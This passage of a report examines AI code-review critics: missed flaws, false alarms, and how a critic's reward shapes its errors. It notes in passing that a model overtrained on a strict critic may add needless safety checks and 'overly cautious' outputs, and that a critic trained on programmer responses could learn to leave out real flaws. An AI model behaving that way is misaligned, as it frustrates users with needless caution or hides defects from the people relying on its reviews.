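None of these counts includes flaws that both the critic and the programmers missed. Datadog tested for such flaws by running Codex on old pull requests that had passed human review and later contributed to service failures. The engineers responsible judged that its comments would have made a difference in about 22% of the incidents. They already knew what had gone wrong, which may have made the figure too high.

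Missed flaws matter more if people treat a critic's silence as approval, which Trębacz and colleagues call a serious risk. Suppose that 20% of pull requests contain a severe bug. If a critic comments on 65% of those and 10% of the others, a pull request without comments has a 9% chance of containing a severe bug. If a more cautious critic comments on 40% of the flawed pull requests and only 2% of the others, its comments are more reliable, but that chance rises to 13%.

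Developers can sometimes improve both precision and recall by giving the critic more information. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught more critical issues, with fewer false alarms, when it could see the whole codebase and run programs. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes how teams can write down local requirements, such as keeping a name that other programs depend on. With these rules, Codex found 98% of the intended violations in OpenAI's main test, compared with 58.3% for the baseline. Srikanth also tested whether the reviewer left acceptable changes alone, but gives no figure, and warns that broad rules "could easily create noise."

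### A critic for training and a critic for people

Trębacz and colleagues argue that the critic used to train a code-writing model should differ from one whose comments people read. During training, no person has to read the false alarms, so the critic can be over-sensitive. It can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended.

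A missed flaw can do more harm in training than a false alarm. For example, a model might write eight programs for one task, four correct and four faulty, with each earning 1 if the critic accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. An over-sensitive critic rejects all the faulty programs and two correct ones. Under GRPO, only the two accepted programs become more likely, and both are correct. A lenient critic makes the same number of errors, accepting all the correct programs and two faulty ones. Training then makes all six accepted programs more likely, including the two faulty ones.

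False alarms are acceptable only up to a point. If the critic regularly objects to correct programs that lack an unnecessary safety check, a model trained on its feedback will learn to add the check everywhere. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy its critic may produce "overly cautious or stylised outputs" that frustrate users.

A critic's reward affects which errors it makes. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a critic that accepts or rejects solutions to programming problems. When the researchers subtracted 0.5 from its reward whenever it accepted a faulty program, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0% on hard problems. But the share of correct programs that it accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. For every 100 correct programs in the test, the critic accepted about 7 fewer faulty programs and rejected about 14 more correct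 ones. The penalty is worthwhile only if accepting a faulty program does at least twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That may be true in training, but people would have to deal with the extra false alarms.

A critic that writes for people can instead learn from how programmers respond to comments. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer comments that programmers had acted on over those they had ignored, which raised its F1 by 3.3 points. When they swapped the labels, the model scored 6 to 9 points lower than with the real labels, so the responses contain a useful signal. But F1 here measures agreement with programmers' actions. A critic trained this way could also learn to leave out real flaws that programmers tend to ignore.
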